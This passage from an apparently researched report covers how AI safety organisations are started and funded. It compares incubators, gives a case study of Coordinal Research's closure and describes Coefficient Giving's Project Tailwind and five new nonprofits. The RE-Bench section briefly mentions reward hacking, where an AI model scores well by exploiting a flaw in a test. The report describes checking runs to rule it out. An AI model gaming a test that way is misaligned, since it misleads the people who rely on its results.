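The co-founder target matters most, since matching was the main purpose of the online phase. At least seven of the eleven organisations listed a single founder when Catalyze introduced them, and Dhyani later told donors that Luthien's team was one person. Wiser Human had two founders and Netholabs had three, though it is unclear how many of them met through Catalyze. Two people who had each listed an organisation of their own later founded Coordinal together, so at least one match took longer than the programme. Even so, Catalyze seems unlikely to have reached its target of three in five.

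In 2025, Catalyze received $74,000 through its fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, on the recommendation of evaluators working for the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) also lists $128,000 for Live Theory, one of the eleven organisations. More than half of that sum depended on other donors giving too. An incubator and its graduates can thus apply to the same funder in the same round.

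Catalyze planned to run several programmes a year from 2026 and advertised for two more staff. By March it was instead concentrating on individual support for founders, including help choosing a problem, introductions to possible co-founders and a stipend. Founders don't have to wait for the next cohort, but they lose the two months of working alongside a group of possible partners and need Catalyze to know the right person to introduce.

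### Eight programmes compared

Several other programmes opened while Catalyze raised money for and ran its pilot. The table combines the programmes' own descriptions with those in two directories, the *Founder Toolkit* and LessWrong's *AI safety and entrepreneurship*. A dash means that current terms are hard to find.

| Programme | Stage | Length | Money | Equity | Co-founder matching | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
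| Catalyze Impact | With or without an idea | Varies; about three months in the pilot | Stipend; introductions to donors and investors | – | Yes | Either |
| Constellation Founders Residency | Settled plan | Six months | None; introductions to funders | None | No | Either |
| Halcyon Futures | Experienced leaders starting something new | – | Grants and investments | When it invests | Introductions | Either |
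| Future of Life Foundation | New organisations | – | – | – | – | – |
| Seldon Lab | Young companies | 12 weeks | Investment at the start | Yes | – | Company |
| Fifty Years' 5050 | Scientists and engineers | 12–14 weeks | – | – | – | Company |
| Entrepreneur First's def/acc | Founders of "defensive" technology companies | – | – | – | – | Company |
| BlueDot's incubator week | Testing an idea and a partner | Five days | Up to $200,000 | None | Participants can bring a partner | Either |

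Halcyon combines a nonprofit with a venture capital firm. The grant directory Granted AI lists seed funding, introductions to co-founders and board seats among Halcyon's services. Halcyon has also offered to supervise MATS fellows who want to build products and organisations (MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*).

Halcyon's founder, Mike McCormick, says it helped launch more than 20 organisations in two years and helped them raise over $300 million, according to Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*. A very small number of companies can make up most of such a total. Goodfire, which develops tools for understanding AI models and which Kidd says Halcyon helped launch, has raised $150 million in a single round. Halcyon also presumably chose its recruits partly for their ability to raise money, so they may have been able to raise a lot without its help.

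The Future of Life Foundation helps start organisations that steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, according to the *Founder Toolkit*. Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme is much broader, because "defensive" technology can include medical software and even autonomous weapons. Founders who want colleagues working on AI safety may want to ask who else will be in their cohort.

### What Seldon added

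Seldon Labs, which runs the Seldon Lab accelerator, is itself a company that takes investment. It planned to run its second programme, with 5 to 10 teams, in San Francisco from January to April 2026. The companies in its first programme had together raised more than $10 million and won contracts with AI developers including xAI and Anthropic.

A commenter asked how much of this would have happened without Seldon. Its co-founder Esben Kran replied that Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment in the companies, which is less than 6% of the total they raised. Kran also credited Seldon with making one company's funding round succeed and with blocking a predatory investor who might have wrecked another company's mission. Kran said Seldon had influenced the companies' strategy less, because the founders had strong opinions of their own.

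This is one organiser's estimate, but it is more useful than the headline total. It is also relevant to the critic's worry about founders' judgement. An accelerator whose founders mostly keep their own strategy has to choose people with good judgement, because it will have trouble improving their judgement later. Seldon named drift away from safety-critical problems as one of the most likely ways its second programme could fail. Contracts with AI developers would not necessarily reveal this drift, since a company could win them with a product that does little for safety.

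### Five days at BlueDot

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, tried a much shorter programme in autumn 2025. Seven people spent five days in its London office taking a version of its AGI strategy course redesigned as an incubator. BlueDot Impact gave one £50,000 grant, to Exona, which is developing insurance-style risk pricing for AI models. Exona soon raised more money and began hiring.

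BlueDot Impact found that it needed a stricter application process and less open-ended debate. For the second week, its *A BlueDot incubator v1* proposed limiting debate about AGI timelines to the first day and bringing in outside experts to hear the pitches. Under BlueDot's preliminary timetable, participants would spend Monday modelling how threats might develop and the next two days consulting experts and designing a response. They would write a pitch on Thursday and ask BlueDot for money on Friday.

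The programme later moved to San Francisco, where BlueDot Impact invites participants to bring a friend and find out whether they would make good co-founders. Teams with a strong pitch can receive $5,000 immediately and up to $45,000 more after two weeks of progress, and the strongest teams can eventually receive $200,000. The first three cohorts produced 11 companies, which had raised a little over $500,000 in total. The average of about $45,000 per company is less than we pay one researcher for three months.

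A week is too short to build an organisation, but long enough to discover that a plan has an obvious flaw or that a friend is a bad business partner. Founders are much better off learning either before they leave a job. In *Incubator Week*, BlueDot Impact says it is open to companies but considers a nonprofit the better form for many AI safety projects.

### Constellation changes its offer

Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses more than 25 AI safety organisations, changed what it offered founders during 2026. In February, it described a four-month incubator, with possible extensions, that accepted applications at any time. The incubator was open to people who did not yet have an idea as well as teams testing one. Participants received workspace and introductions to funders and customers, and could look for co-founders among others in the building. By April, Constellation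 also promised funding and operational support in its list of programmes.

In October, Constellation opened applications for a Founders Residency. From January to July 2027, three to six teams will work in its building at least three days a week. Constellation does not fund them, take equity, act as their fiscal sponsor or run their accounts. It can probably sponsor visas for a few founders. It expects most teams to have money already, and can introduce the others to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more.

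Each team in the residency gets desks for up to four people and a member of Constellation's staff who helps with decisions and introductions. The residency has no curriculum. A review in about the fourth month covers what the organisation needs next, and most teams are expected to move to their own offices at the end.

Constellation gives two reasons for this design. First, people exploring ideas already have plenty of support, and established organisations have their own networks. Founders in between may have a plan, some early money and part of a team, but not the staff or contacts to go further. Second, Constellation thinks these founders lack suitable colleagues and frank advice more than they lack money. It sends people who are still choosing an idea to its Astra Fellowship, where a senior mentor helps them define a project.

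The other reason is location. Economists and geographers call a place where related organisations share workers, investors and unwritten practical knowledge a "cluster". Silicon Valley is the usual example, and Constellation argues that Berkeley has become the equivalent for AI safety. A founder there might meet their first engineer over lunch, or hear from an experienced evaluator why a test will not work.

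This is plausible for a team that already has a grant and an employer. It explains less well why Constellation would leave out operational support, since a team hiring its first staff needs payroll more than someone still looking for an idea does. Founders can get that support from a fiscal sponsor, and Constellation lets them join other programmes at the same time, including Project Tailwind. But a team may now need separate agreements for funding, administration and office space, and have to negotiate them while trying to do research.

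A cluster can also make people think alike. Refine's organiser blamed its failure to find new research agendas partly on recruiting from a narrow community. Founders working among Berkeley's AI safety researchers will get expert criticism, but mostly from people who share many of their assumptions. Someone designing a tool for hospitals or European regulators might learn more by working near them. Talos Network is testing an incubator for policy groups through its fellowship, so Europe may soon have its own programme for them.

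### The right stage for each programme

Catalyze and BlueDot suit people with no co-founder or settled idea better than Constellation does. BlueDot's week is the quicker first test, and it especially suits two friends considering a project together. Catalyze can help for longer and look for a partner for someone who arrives alone, although its pilot gives little evidence that its matches last.

Seldon and 5050 suit founders who can name a paying customer. A nonprofit would get little from learning to sell to companies, and a founder who takes investment also takes on shareholders who expect growth. Halcyon is a better choice for a senior person who could lead an organisation but has never worked in AI safety, if Halcyon agrees.

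Of these programmes, Constellation's residency suits our three researchers best because they already have a plan and a team. They would still need to raise their $600,000, find a fiscal sponsor and negotiate access to unreleased models. If they already had the money and lived in Berkeley, six months at Constellation might help them find an engineer and a developer willing to try their method. If they lived in London and had children at school, moving to California for six months would be a major disruption in exchange for desks and introductions.

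None of these programmes clearly offers a nonprofit founder a secure salary for two years, so they may deter the same experienced people as the earlier incubators did. When EA Funds launched a fund for projects on transformative AI in 2026, it argued that dependable early money leads more people to try to found organisations by making the attempt less risky.

### Who gets the credit

People who join these programmes differ from other potential founders in ways that affect the results. They have heard of the programme, want to start something, and can spend weeks or months away from ordinary work. The programmes then select the most promising applicants. Catalyze's eleven organisations came from more than 200 applicants, and some of the people it chose would probably have founded something without it. Their success is therefore weak evidence that the programme helped them, and weaker evidence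 that it would help a mid-career engineer who did not apply because they could not leave work for that long.

Several programmes can also claim the same success. When TamperSec appeared in Catalyze's cohort, it had been working full time since September 2024, with support from Catalyze, Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and def/acc. Kidd credits Halcyon with helping to launch Lucid Computing, which was also in Seldon's first batch. Adding up the programmes' totals would count such companies more than once. Each programme may have helped, but readers cannot tell from TamperSec's progress which of its four supporters mattered, or whether it needed all of them.

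A fairer evaluation would compare a programme's graduates with applicants who narrowly missed a place, as researchers did for Start-Up Chile, but the cohorts are small. If four of eleven graduates raised $1 million and only two of eleven near-misses did, the difference could easily be luck. Constellation's three to six teams would provide even less evidence. The programmes would have to pool several years of applicants, score them in the same way and count each organisation once, including those that closed.

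## Coordinal Research, from founder programme to closure, 2024 to 2026

Coordinal Research tried to automate AI safety research. A researcher would describe a project in a sentence or two, such as repeating a published experiment with one change. Coordinal's software would set up a computer, write the code, run the experiment and return a report, with a record of each step for people to check. Ronak Mehta developed the idea in Catalyze's pilot in late 2024 and gave up on it in spring 2026. Few other founders have described a failed AI safety organisation in as much detail as he has.

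A member of Apollo Research made a similar case in 2025, arguing in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that using AI for safety work should already be a priority. Coordinal warned on its funding page that developers were using AI agents to make models more capable and that safety research was falling behind.

### Three partners in 15 months

Mehta had a doctorate in machine learning and had worked as an engineer at a language-model startup. He took part in the MATS training programme in summer 2024, left his job that autumn and joined Catalyze. His first partnership with a co-founder there ended in late January 2025. He then teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau, an independent safety researcher from the same programme.

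The pair spent much of the first half of 2025 applying for grants. They approached ARIA, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Foresight, without success. In April a contact at a shared office reintroduced Mehta to a funder who had turned him down after his Catalyze pitch. Mehta spent about three hours on one email, and this time the funder agreed.

Coordinal raised $125,062 through Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects. The money came in six donations, the largest of them $85,000. The $110,000 that Catalyze credits to its donor network is probably part of this total.

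The donors had given to a planned nonprofit, but Mehta and Thibodeau could not settle on a legal form. Mehta eventually spent a day setting up a Delaware company, which the two owned equally. They turned the donations into an investment through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), under which an investor pays now and receives shares later. The SAFE's "most favoured nation" clause let the donors claim any better terms given to later investors. Mehta told the donors that Manifund would return any proceeds, such as from a sale of the company, to their accounts on the site.

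In September 2025 Coordinal joined 5050, the investment firm Fifty Years' accelerator, which charges nothing and takes no shares. Mehta and Thibodeau separated as co-founders in October. Mehta began working with a new co-founder in November, and they separated in late January 2026.

By then Mehta was talking to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which was interested in an organisation that could automate the replication of research. He sent the funder a one-year budget of $1 million. It declined in April, and in May he announced that he was winding Coordinal down. The company is dormant, and the SAFE still applies if he revives it.

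### What $125,000 pays for

Mehta says that more than half the money went on computing and contractors. That left less than $62,500 for salaries. Two founders splitting this over six months would each get at most about $5,200 a month before tax, which is very little in the San Francisco Bay Area. If each had earned $120,000 a year, the salary money would have lasted about three months.

At our three researchers' rate, two people would spend $125,000 in less than four months. Coordinal lasted longer because Mehta worked largely for free. He also spent about $5,000 a month of his own money while waiting for grant decisions, so a six-month wait cost him about $30,000.

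The $1 million budget better reflects what Mehta thought the work needed. It covered three engineers or researchers, the equivalent of two full-time contractors, a half-time operations manager and $250,000 for computing. The remaining $750,000 works out at about $136,000 per full-time position. At the full budget's rate of spending, the original $125,000 would have lasted about six weeks.

### Grants that are too small

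Mehta suggests that a grant too small for the work may do net harm. It pays for enough progress to keep the founders trying, but not enough to finish anything that would attract more money. They spend much of their time on the next application, and ration their money in case it fails, when they could be doing useful work at an established organisation. He thinks founders need at least six to twelve months in a row without having to think about fundraising.

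*There should be more alignment-driven startups* describes the same pattern, with founders who "raise too little, too late" and lose research time to fundraising. Coordinal's funding page, however, said the founders were confident they could persuade larger grantmakers to fund them within three months, once they had examples of automated research to show.

But a small grant does not always do harm. Luthien also started on less than $200,000 but had only one person to pay. Mehta says he was too frugal early on and should have spent his own money on a measurable technical result six to ten months sooner, instead of building a platform.

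The result he had in mind eventually cost about $30,000, so Coordinal's $125,000 was more than enough to test the idea behind the platform, though too little for the platform itself. A funder who can offer only a small grant could pay for such a test and agree a date for deciding whether to continue. A founder who accepts a small grant for a much larger plan may complete neither the plan nor the test.

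### A good score, too late

Mehta got the result in early 2026 on RE-Bench, METR's benchmark for measuring how well AI does machine-learning research engineering. It has seven open-ended tasks, such as making a program run faster on a graphics processor. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the code supplied at the start of each task scores 0 and a human expert baseline scores 1. The final score is the average across tasks.

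Mehta ran the full set about 17 times and individual tasks another 77 times. Over a month, he raised the average, excluding outliers, from 0.547 to 1.624. He used Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, so the gain did not come from a newer model. By the end, six of the seven tasks reliably produced genuine results, with no technical faults or reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test). Three were well above the human baseline.

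| Result | Date | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinal, at the start | Early 2026 | 0.547 |
| Best AI result found by Epoch AI | End of 2024 | 0.61 |
| Human expert baseline | – | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 1.27 |
| Coordinal, at the end | Early 2026 | 1.624 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the maximum | – | 1.82 |

The two Gemini scores come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and are not directly comparable with Coordinal's. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro, it left out two tasks that need internet access and gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the others, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Coordinal's score is still impressive for one person using an older model.

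However, newer models could soon do well without Coordinal's software. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which counts successes rather than averaging scores, gives Claude Sonnet 4 a success rate of 11% and the later Claude Opus 4.6 97%. Mehta sent his results to METR but got no clear response, and he did not press for one because new models were already matching his scores. With the same model and $30,000 in mid-2025, he might have been well ahead of everyone else when he was looking for funding.

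A high score would not have proved his larger claim that AI can automate AI research, though. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks, unlike real AI research, are tidy and give quick feedback.

### Company tools catch up

Coordinal's founders had listed four ways the project might fail: AI might not be good enough, computing might cost too much, researchers might not adopt the tools, or the tools might help people make AI more capable. They did not list the possibility that an AI company would build much the same thing.

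Coordinal began with its own scaffold, software that gives an AI model the tools and instructions to carry out long tasks. In February 2025 Anthropic released an early version of its programming agent, Claude Code (*Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). At first Mehta thought his scaffold was at least as good, but Claude Code later overtook it.

The same thing happened to his smaller tools. One helped a programmer run several agents at once, each in a separate copy of the code called a worktree. Claude Code gained built-in support for worktrees in February 2026, according to *Claude Code February 2026 Updates* (2026). Mehta and Thibodeau had also considered selling oversight tools based on hooks, which run a programmer's own checks at set points in an agent's work. VentureBeat's *Claude Code 2.1.0 arrives with smoother workflows and smarter agents* reported that new features, including more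 hooks, reduced the scaffolding teams had to build by hand.

It is hard for a tiny organisation to compete with this. A single update in Anthropic's *Changelog* lists about 50 changes, and Anthropic released more than a dozen versions in February 2026 alone. AI companies were also supporting research on Coordinal's main goal. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a paper from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that automated researchers could devise training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of alignment failure.

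The AI companies' better tools made Coordinal's work redundant, but they also help safety researchers. However, Mehta wanted to speed up safety research in particular, and a general programming agent helps everyone, including people making models more capable. Founders could avoid becoming redundant by building only what a developer has little reason to build, or what outsiders need in order to be independent. For example, our three researchers could run their evaluation on a company's software and put their effort into the test questions.

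### What another vehicle could have changed

Becoming a company made some of Coordinal's problems worse. According to Thibodeau, the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, rejected an application because it cannot fund companies. The founders had told the fund two weeks earlier that they were becoming a nonprofit, but this was too late for that funding round. They later became a company after all, partly because grant decisions were so slow. A fiscal sponsor could have accepted grants for them while they decided. Its fee, at 7% of spending, would have cost about $8,000 of the $125,000.

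Mehta also found that investors mostly wanted security products, such as software that sits between an AI model and its users. This is a little too narrow, since *Fifty Years requests for startups* asks for five kinds of company, including ones that would help people interpret models or test their effects on mental health. But all five have likely paying customers, and research automation for safety researchers has far fewer. A nonprofit would not have had to please investors, but it also would not have had access to their investment. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* estimates that venture capitalists put about $190 billion into AI in 2025, which helps explain why founders are tempted by venture funding.

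Thibodeau had gone back and forth on this choice for three years. Thibodeau complained in *What makes an AI startup net positive for safety* that the same person might approve of a startup one month and object to it the next. A commenter asked who would buy a safety startup's product and why, and Coordinal never had a convincing answer.

Mehta says he was building an organisation, doing research engineering and running cloud computing systems all at once. He estimates that hiring people for these jobs would have cost nearly $1 million a year. A sponsor could have taken over the administration, and there would have been no company shares to divide when a co-founder left. A sponsor would not have supplied a cloud engineer, but a focused research organisation or an AI company could have, if either had wanted the project. Mehta now wonders whether he needed an organisation at all, or only independent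 funding and a loose affiliation with an existing one.

### What it could not

Changing the vehicle would not have created more large funders. Mehta says nonprofit founders effectively have to convince one big funder, Coefficient Giving. This was not true at Coordinal's first stage, when it applied to several grantmakers and got its money from individual donors, but it is closer to the truth for a $1 million budget. Even a smaller funder could be hard to persuade. According to Mehta, one potential funder passed specifically because Mehta had not estimated the project's cost-effectiveness. He had thought such figures meaningless, but now thinks he should have compromised.

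Another legal form would not have made Mehta show people his work either. He rarely thought anything was ready, so he kept adding features. When he gave a friend the app to try in mid-February 2026, the friend could not work out how to use it. By then he had been through two founder programmes, where advisers and other founders were available, and a funder had told him a year earlier to improve the interface. A board with fixed milestones might have pushed him harder, but it could not have tested the app for him.

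Mehta thinks both separations after incorporation were right and wishes he had made them sooner. Programmes and funders encourage founders to find partners, but he thinks he might have done better alone. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that he had three jobs. He may have needed employees more than co-founders, but he could not afford to hire any.

### The funder's answer

Mehta says Coefficient Giving turned down the $1 million budget because he did not have enough research experience. He had a doctorate and had been through MATS, so the funder presumably wanted someone who had led more research. The RE-Bench score would not have fully answered this objection, because it was evidence of engineering skill more than of judgement about which safety questions to study. A different host might have answered it, since a senior researcher at a university or an established nonprofit could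 have supervised the project, if Mehta could have found one willing.

Manifund's records confirm the donations, and Thibodeau's comments confirm the trouble over legal form. The rest relies largely on Mehta's account, which he shared with both former co-founders before publishing it. He deliberately said little about why they separated. Coefficient Giving may have had other reasons for its decision, such as the departure of two co-founders in four months. Mehta is a reliable source on what he spent, what he built and when he became exhausted, but he cannot know whether Coordinal would have survived with more money or as a nonprofit. One failure is also weak evidence of how often Catalyze's other founders will succeed.

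In May 2026 Mehta was pessimistic about starting new organisations with the funding then available. Funders began offering founders larger sums that September.

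## Funders recruiting founders, December 2025 to December 2026

Ronak Mehta spent much of 2025 looking for a funder. That December, however, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance and policy team at Coefficient Giving, said that perhaps most of the activities that would help AI safety still had no significant project behind them, mainly because of a lack of promising applications. Coefficient Giving had by then funded dozens of AI safety projects over ten years.

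The gaps on Muehlhauser's list included:

- policy advice and advocacy in important countries that few groups work on
- better model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its model to behave
- software to detect and block attempts to steal a model's weights
- tools for spotting dangerous AI behaviour in ordinary use
- ways for companies or countries to calm a crisis
- a more reliable system for recording and reporting AI incidents
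- technology for checking whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty

Several of these would bring in little revenue and produce few academic papers, so they resemble the work that focused research organisations are set up to do. A crisis channel needs an organisation that rival companies and governments all trust, and a company safety team could not easily earn that trust.

### Looking for founders takes staff

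Coefficient Giving's remedy was "active grantmaking", in which its staff define a project that would fill a gap, look for someone to lead it, and persuade that person to accept the money. They then reshape the plan around the founder's strengths. Rethink Priorities' Existential Security Team had also chosen ideas before looking for founders, but it could offer its only founding team about $65,000, while a large funder can promise a founder several years' salary.

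Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than reading applications. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Julian Hazell, 2026) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, though Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If those people direct $1 billion in 2026, that is about $17 million to $33 million per person.

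Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years as a grantmaker. Proposals that might have deserved money regularly failed, or waited too long, because nobody had time to examine them. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied.

One commenter on the job advertisement doubted that the shortage was of grantmakers. The commenter named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why they did not already have it. Muehlhauser replied that such groups might want other funders, might have received a grant recently, or might be waiting in the queue. He added that some could spend more, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.

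This is a reasonable answer, and it also suggests that the shortage matters less for established groups than for new ones, where someone has to judge the founders without an organisation's track record. But the people making the argument had an interest in it, since Coefficient Giving was recruiting grantmakers and Hazell was about to join another funder.

The change also made it harder for people unknown to funders to get funding, because funders can only recruit founders they have heard of. Coefficient Giving paused an open call for AI governance proposals, to which unknown teams could apply, partly to free staff for active grantmaking.

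### How Project Tailwind works

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving combined its search with a new public call. Its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". *About Project Tailwind* argues that AI needs institutions like aviation's certification authorities and accident investigators and finance's independent auditors, and that someone has to found them.

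Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains most of the process:

1. Coefficient Giving publishes a list of initiatives it would like someone to start. Founders can also propose their own.
2. It looks for candidates through talent scouts and direct approaches, pays a bounty for successful referrals, and holds pitch days and workshops with other organisations.
3. Candidates send a submission. An automatic filter removes ideas that are not directly about catastrophic risks from AI, along with anything that appears to be AI-generated.
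4. Promising candidates receive an invitation to write a proposal about their record, their abilities and their plans. Especially strong candidates can skip this step.
5. The candidates discuss their plans with Coefficient Giving's staff in a short pitch meeting.
6. Coefficient Giving aims to decide rapidly and pay soon afterwards.

The grants come in three sizes:

| Stage | Amount | Period | Purpose |
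|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9–18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18–36 months | Launch and expand an organisation |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | – | Start with an outstanding team, or expand one with a strong record |

Founders can apply for the next stage as soon as they are ready, even three months into a pre-seed grant. Coefficient Giving also tells them to pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries. These terms address several of Mehta's complaints, since even the smallest pre-seed grant is larger than everything Coordinal raised and is meant to last at least nine months. His $1 million budget would have been well within the pre-seed range, but his lack of research experience, which he blamed for his rejection, might still have counted against him.

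At their usual $200,000 a year each, our three researchers would need $450,000 for 9 months or $900,000 for 18, so a pre-seed grant suits them. They could apply for one as individuals before setting up a legal entity, but for a seed grant they would need their own entity or a fiscal sponsor. Tailwind can fund public benefit corporations, though Coefficient Giving warns that funding any company adds some time and complexity. Neither grant would give them model access.

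Coefficient Giving does not expect to answer every submission, so a founder rejected because their own writing was mistaken for AI-generated text might never learn why. It may also close the call if too many people apply.

Coefficient Giving advises candidates to talk first to people who may already be working on the problem, and suggests using a pre-seed grant to do so. Candidates who conclude that an existing organisation should do the work can ask for money to start a team there, so a Tailwind grant need not produce a new organisation. This option is useful for anyone whose project needs another group's staff, equipment or reputation.

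Results are hard to find so far, and three months is too short to judge the programme, because even a nine-month grant from its first week would run until June 2027. Coefficient Giving approved large grants for two new nonprofits, Resolution and the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, before it launched Tailwind, so neither grant came from the public call. Both show what its grantmakers were willing to fund.

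### Five new nonprofits

Resolution, which launched as Sequent, has by far the most money. Its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation.

Resolution wants to find good reasons to expect a superintelligent system to be safe before anyone trains it. It will pursue several kinds of mathematical theory at once, test them in experiments and use AI to speed up the research. All of these approaches could fail, but success in one might fill a gap in another.

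The launch announcement *Resolution (fka Sequent)* argues that the work needs a large organisation. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, separate groups that share ideas every six months will have few chances to learn from one another. A large organisation can also spread the cost of strong security across many projects, and AI companies may refuse to share unreleased models with anyone who lacks that security. Our three researchers could not easily pay for it themselves.

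*Resolution (fka Sequent)* also explains why the founders did not join an AI company, even though doing so would have given them access to models. They think they "might need to yell" if they find only obstacles to alignment, and that this is easier from outside. They also believe safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches.

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute received an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving. According to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026), the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics academics to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI engineers and researchers. It aims to develop methods for measuring AI risks and to encourage ways of reducing them. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder approved the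 grant 12 days after first speaking with the founder, Jacob Tsimerman.

RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, also relies on theory. Its founders model their approach on cryptography. Early codes were repeatedly broken and patched until researchers learned to define security precisely and build systems that met the definition under stated assumptions. RESI wants to do the same for AI, because testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. It is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and plans working groups on subjects such as verification, incentives and law. A figure for its funding is hard to find.

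Rishub Jain left Google DeepMind to start Sampura Research, a nonprofit. NDTV Profit reports that Jain and Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee, have raised $6.5 million and been promised another $4.2 million. They are building a "judge" that combines people and AI to catch unsafe behaviour by other AI systems. It might, for example, refer a decision to a person when its AI component has low confidence. They will publish a leaderboard comparing it with human reviewers and AI-only judges.

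Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, questions whether a general benchmark can show that a model is safe. Regulators test a drug for a specific illness, dose and type of patient, and West wants AI evaluations to be similarly specific. Jain and Jacob accept that AI judges may turn out to evaluate AI best without human help. A leaderboard that includes AI-only judges could show whether they do.

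After leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of AI developers. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff. Its funders include Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, and employees of leading AI companies. AVERI does not expect to depend on new laws, because Brundage thinks insurers and large customers may demand audits first.

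### What the founders have in common

All five nonprofits have a founder with a strong record in research or policy:

| Nonprofit | Founder | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute; formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | Jacob Tsimerman | Won the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, in July 2026; took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI |
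| RESI | Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai | Goldwasser won the Turing Award; Vaikuntanathan is a leading cryptographer; Kalai worked on safety at OpenAI |
| Sampura Research | Rishub Jain | Worked on AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, and then on AI safety |
| AVERI | Miles Brundage | Led policy research at OpenAI |

Each list of founders includes someone who has worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. Coefficient Giving thinks many staff at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and the resignations of autumn 2026 may have given it more candidates.

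A record like this makes it easier to decide quickly. A grantmaker can learn a lot about Tsimerman's mathematics in 12 days because other mathematicians have spent years checking it. Judging three unknown researchers would take much longer, and the grantmaker might never get round to it. The new money has therefore gone mainly to people who would probably have found it easiest to raise funds anyway.

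Jain's case is the best evidence that a funder can change what a founder does. Jain had considered becoming an independent researcher and first asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research expenses. Jake Mendel, who works on Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, encouraged Jain to return with a more ambitious proposal. Without this advice, Jain might well have continued alone. The funder's effect on Resolution is harder to judge because the founders had already planned to raise $100 million to $150 million.

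Hazell gives an older example of a small, early grant that succeeded. In 2019 Coefficient Giving, under its former name, gave $250,000 to a student side project that became the MATS training programme. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and MATS now trains about 100 people at a time. The students had no long record of running such programmes, so a funder that waited for famous founders would have missed them. However, funders tend to remember their successes better than the many small grants that led nowhere.

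### Sixty grants through existing institutions

A funder can also expand the field without creating many organisations. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first 60 grants and an increase in the total available to £27 million, which is less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving promised to Resolution alone.

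The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed them all for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the team's ability, then invited 101 teams to submit full applications. Its staff helped those teams improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board considered them. About 59% of the shortlisted teams received a grant, or at most 7.5% of all applicants.

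Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* gives a typical range of £50,000 to £1 million per project, sometimes with computing resources and expert advice. Even if the whole £27 million went to the first 60 projects, the average would be only £450,000, which is enough to pay for a few researchers at a university but not to build an organisation of 40 people.

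The projects are more varied than the five new nonprofits. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems. Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training easier to predict. LawZero, already an independent nonprofit, received a grant for Scientist AI. Most academics on such projects can keep their jobs.

This approach suits researchers who can contribute to AI safety without leaving their own field. It also lets a funder try 60 ideas and accept that many will fail. But a university team may face slow hiring and the other problems that the Future of Humanity Institute had. The grants do little to support work that needs dozens of engineers in one place, or a permanent service such as incident reporting.

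The two approaches have competed for staff as well as applicants. Irving's team at the UK AI Security Institute ran the Alignment Project, a broad programme, but Irving and several colleagues then left to start Resolution, a single new organisation. Resolution may also use a small part of its grant to fund outside research.

### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

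This helps founders, but it makes them more dependent on one organisation's judgement. Resolution says it will start with Coefficient Giving as its only funder and hopes to raise money from several sources later. If Coefficient Giving lost confidence in the research or changed its priorities, Resolution would have to replace the largest funder in the field, and few others could pay for it.

The same grantmakers also decide how much to give established groups. Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI's renewal is worth $68 million over three years, and the $22.7 million it received in October may be the first year's payment, since it is about a third of the total. Making another large grant to Redwood or Epoch would take less time than finding founders for a new project, so a new project must be attractive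 enough to justify the extra work.

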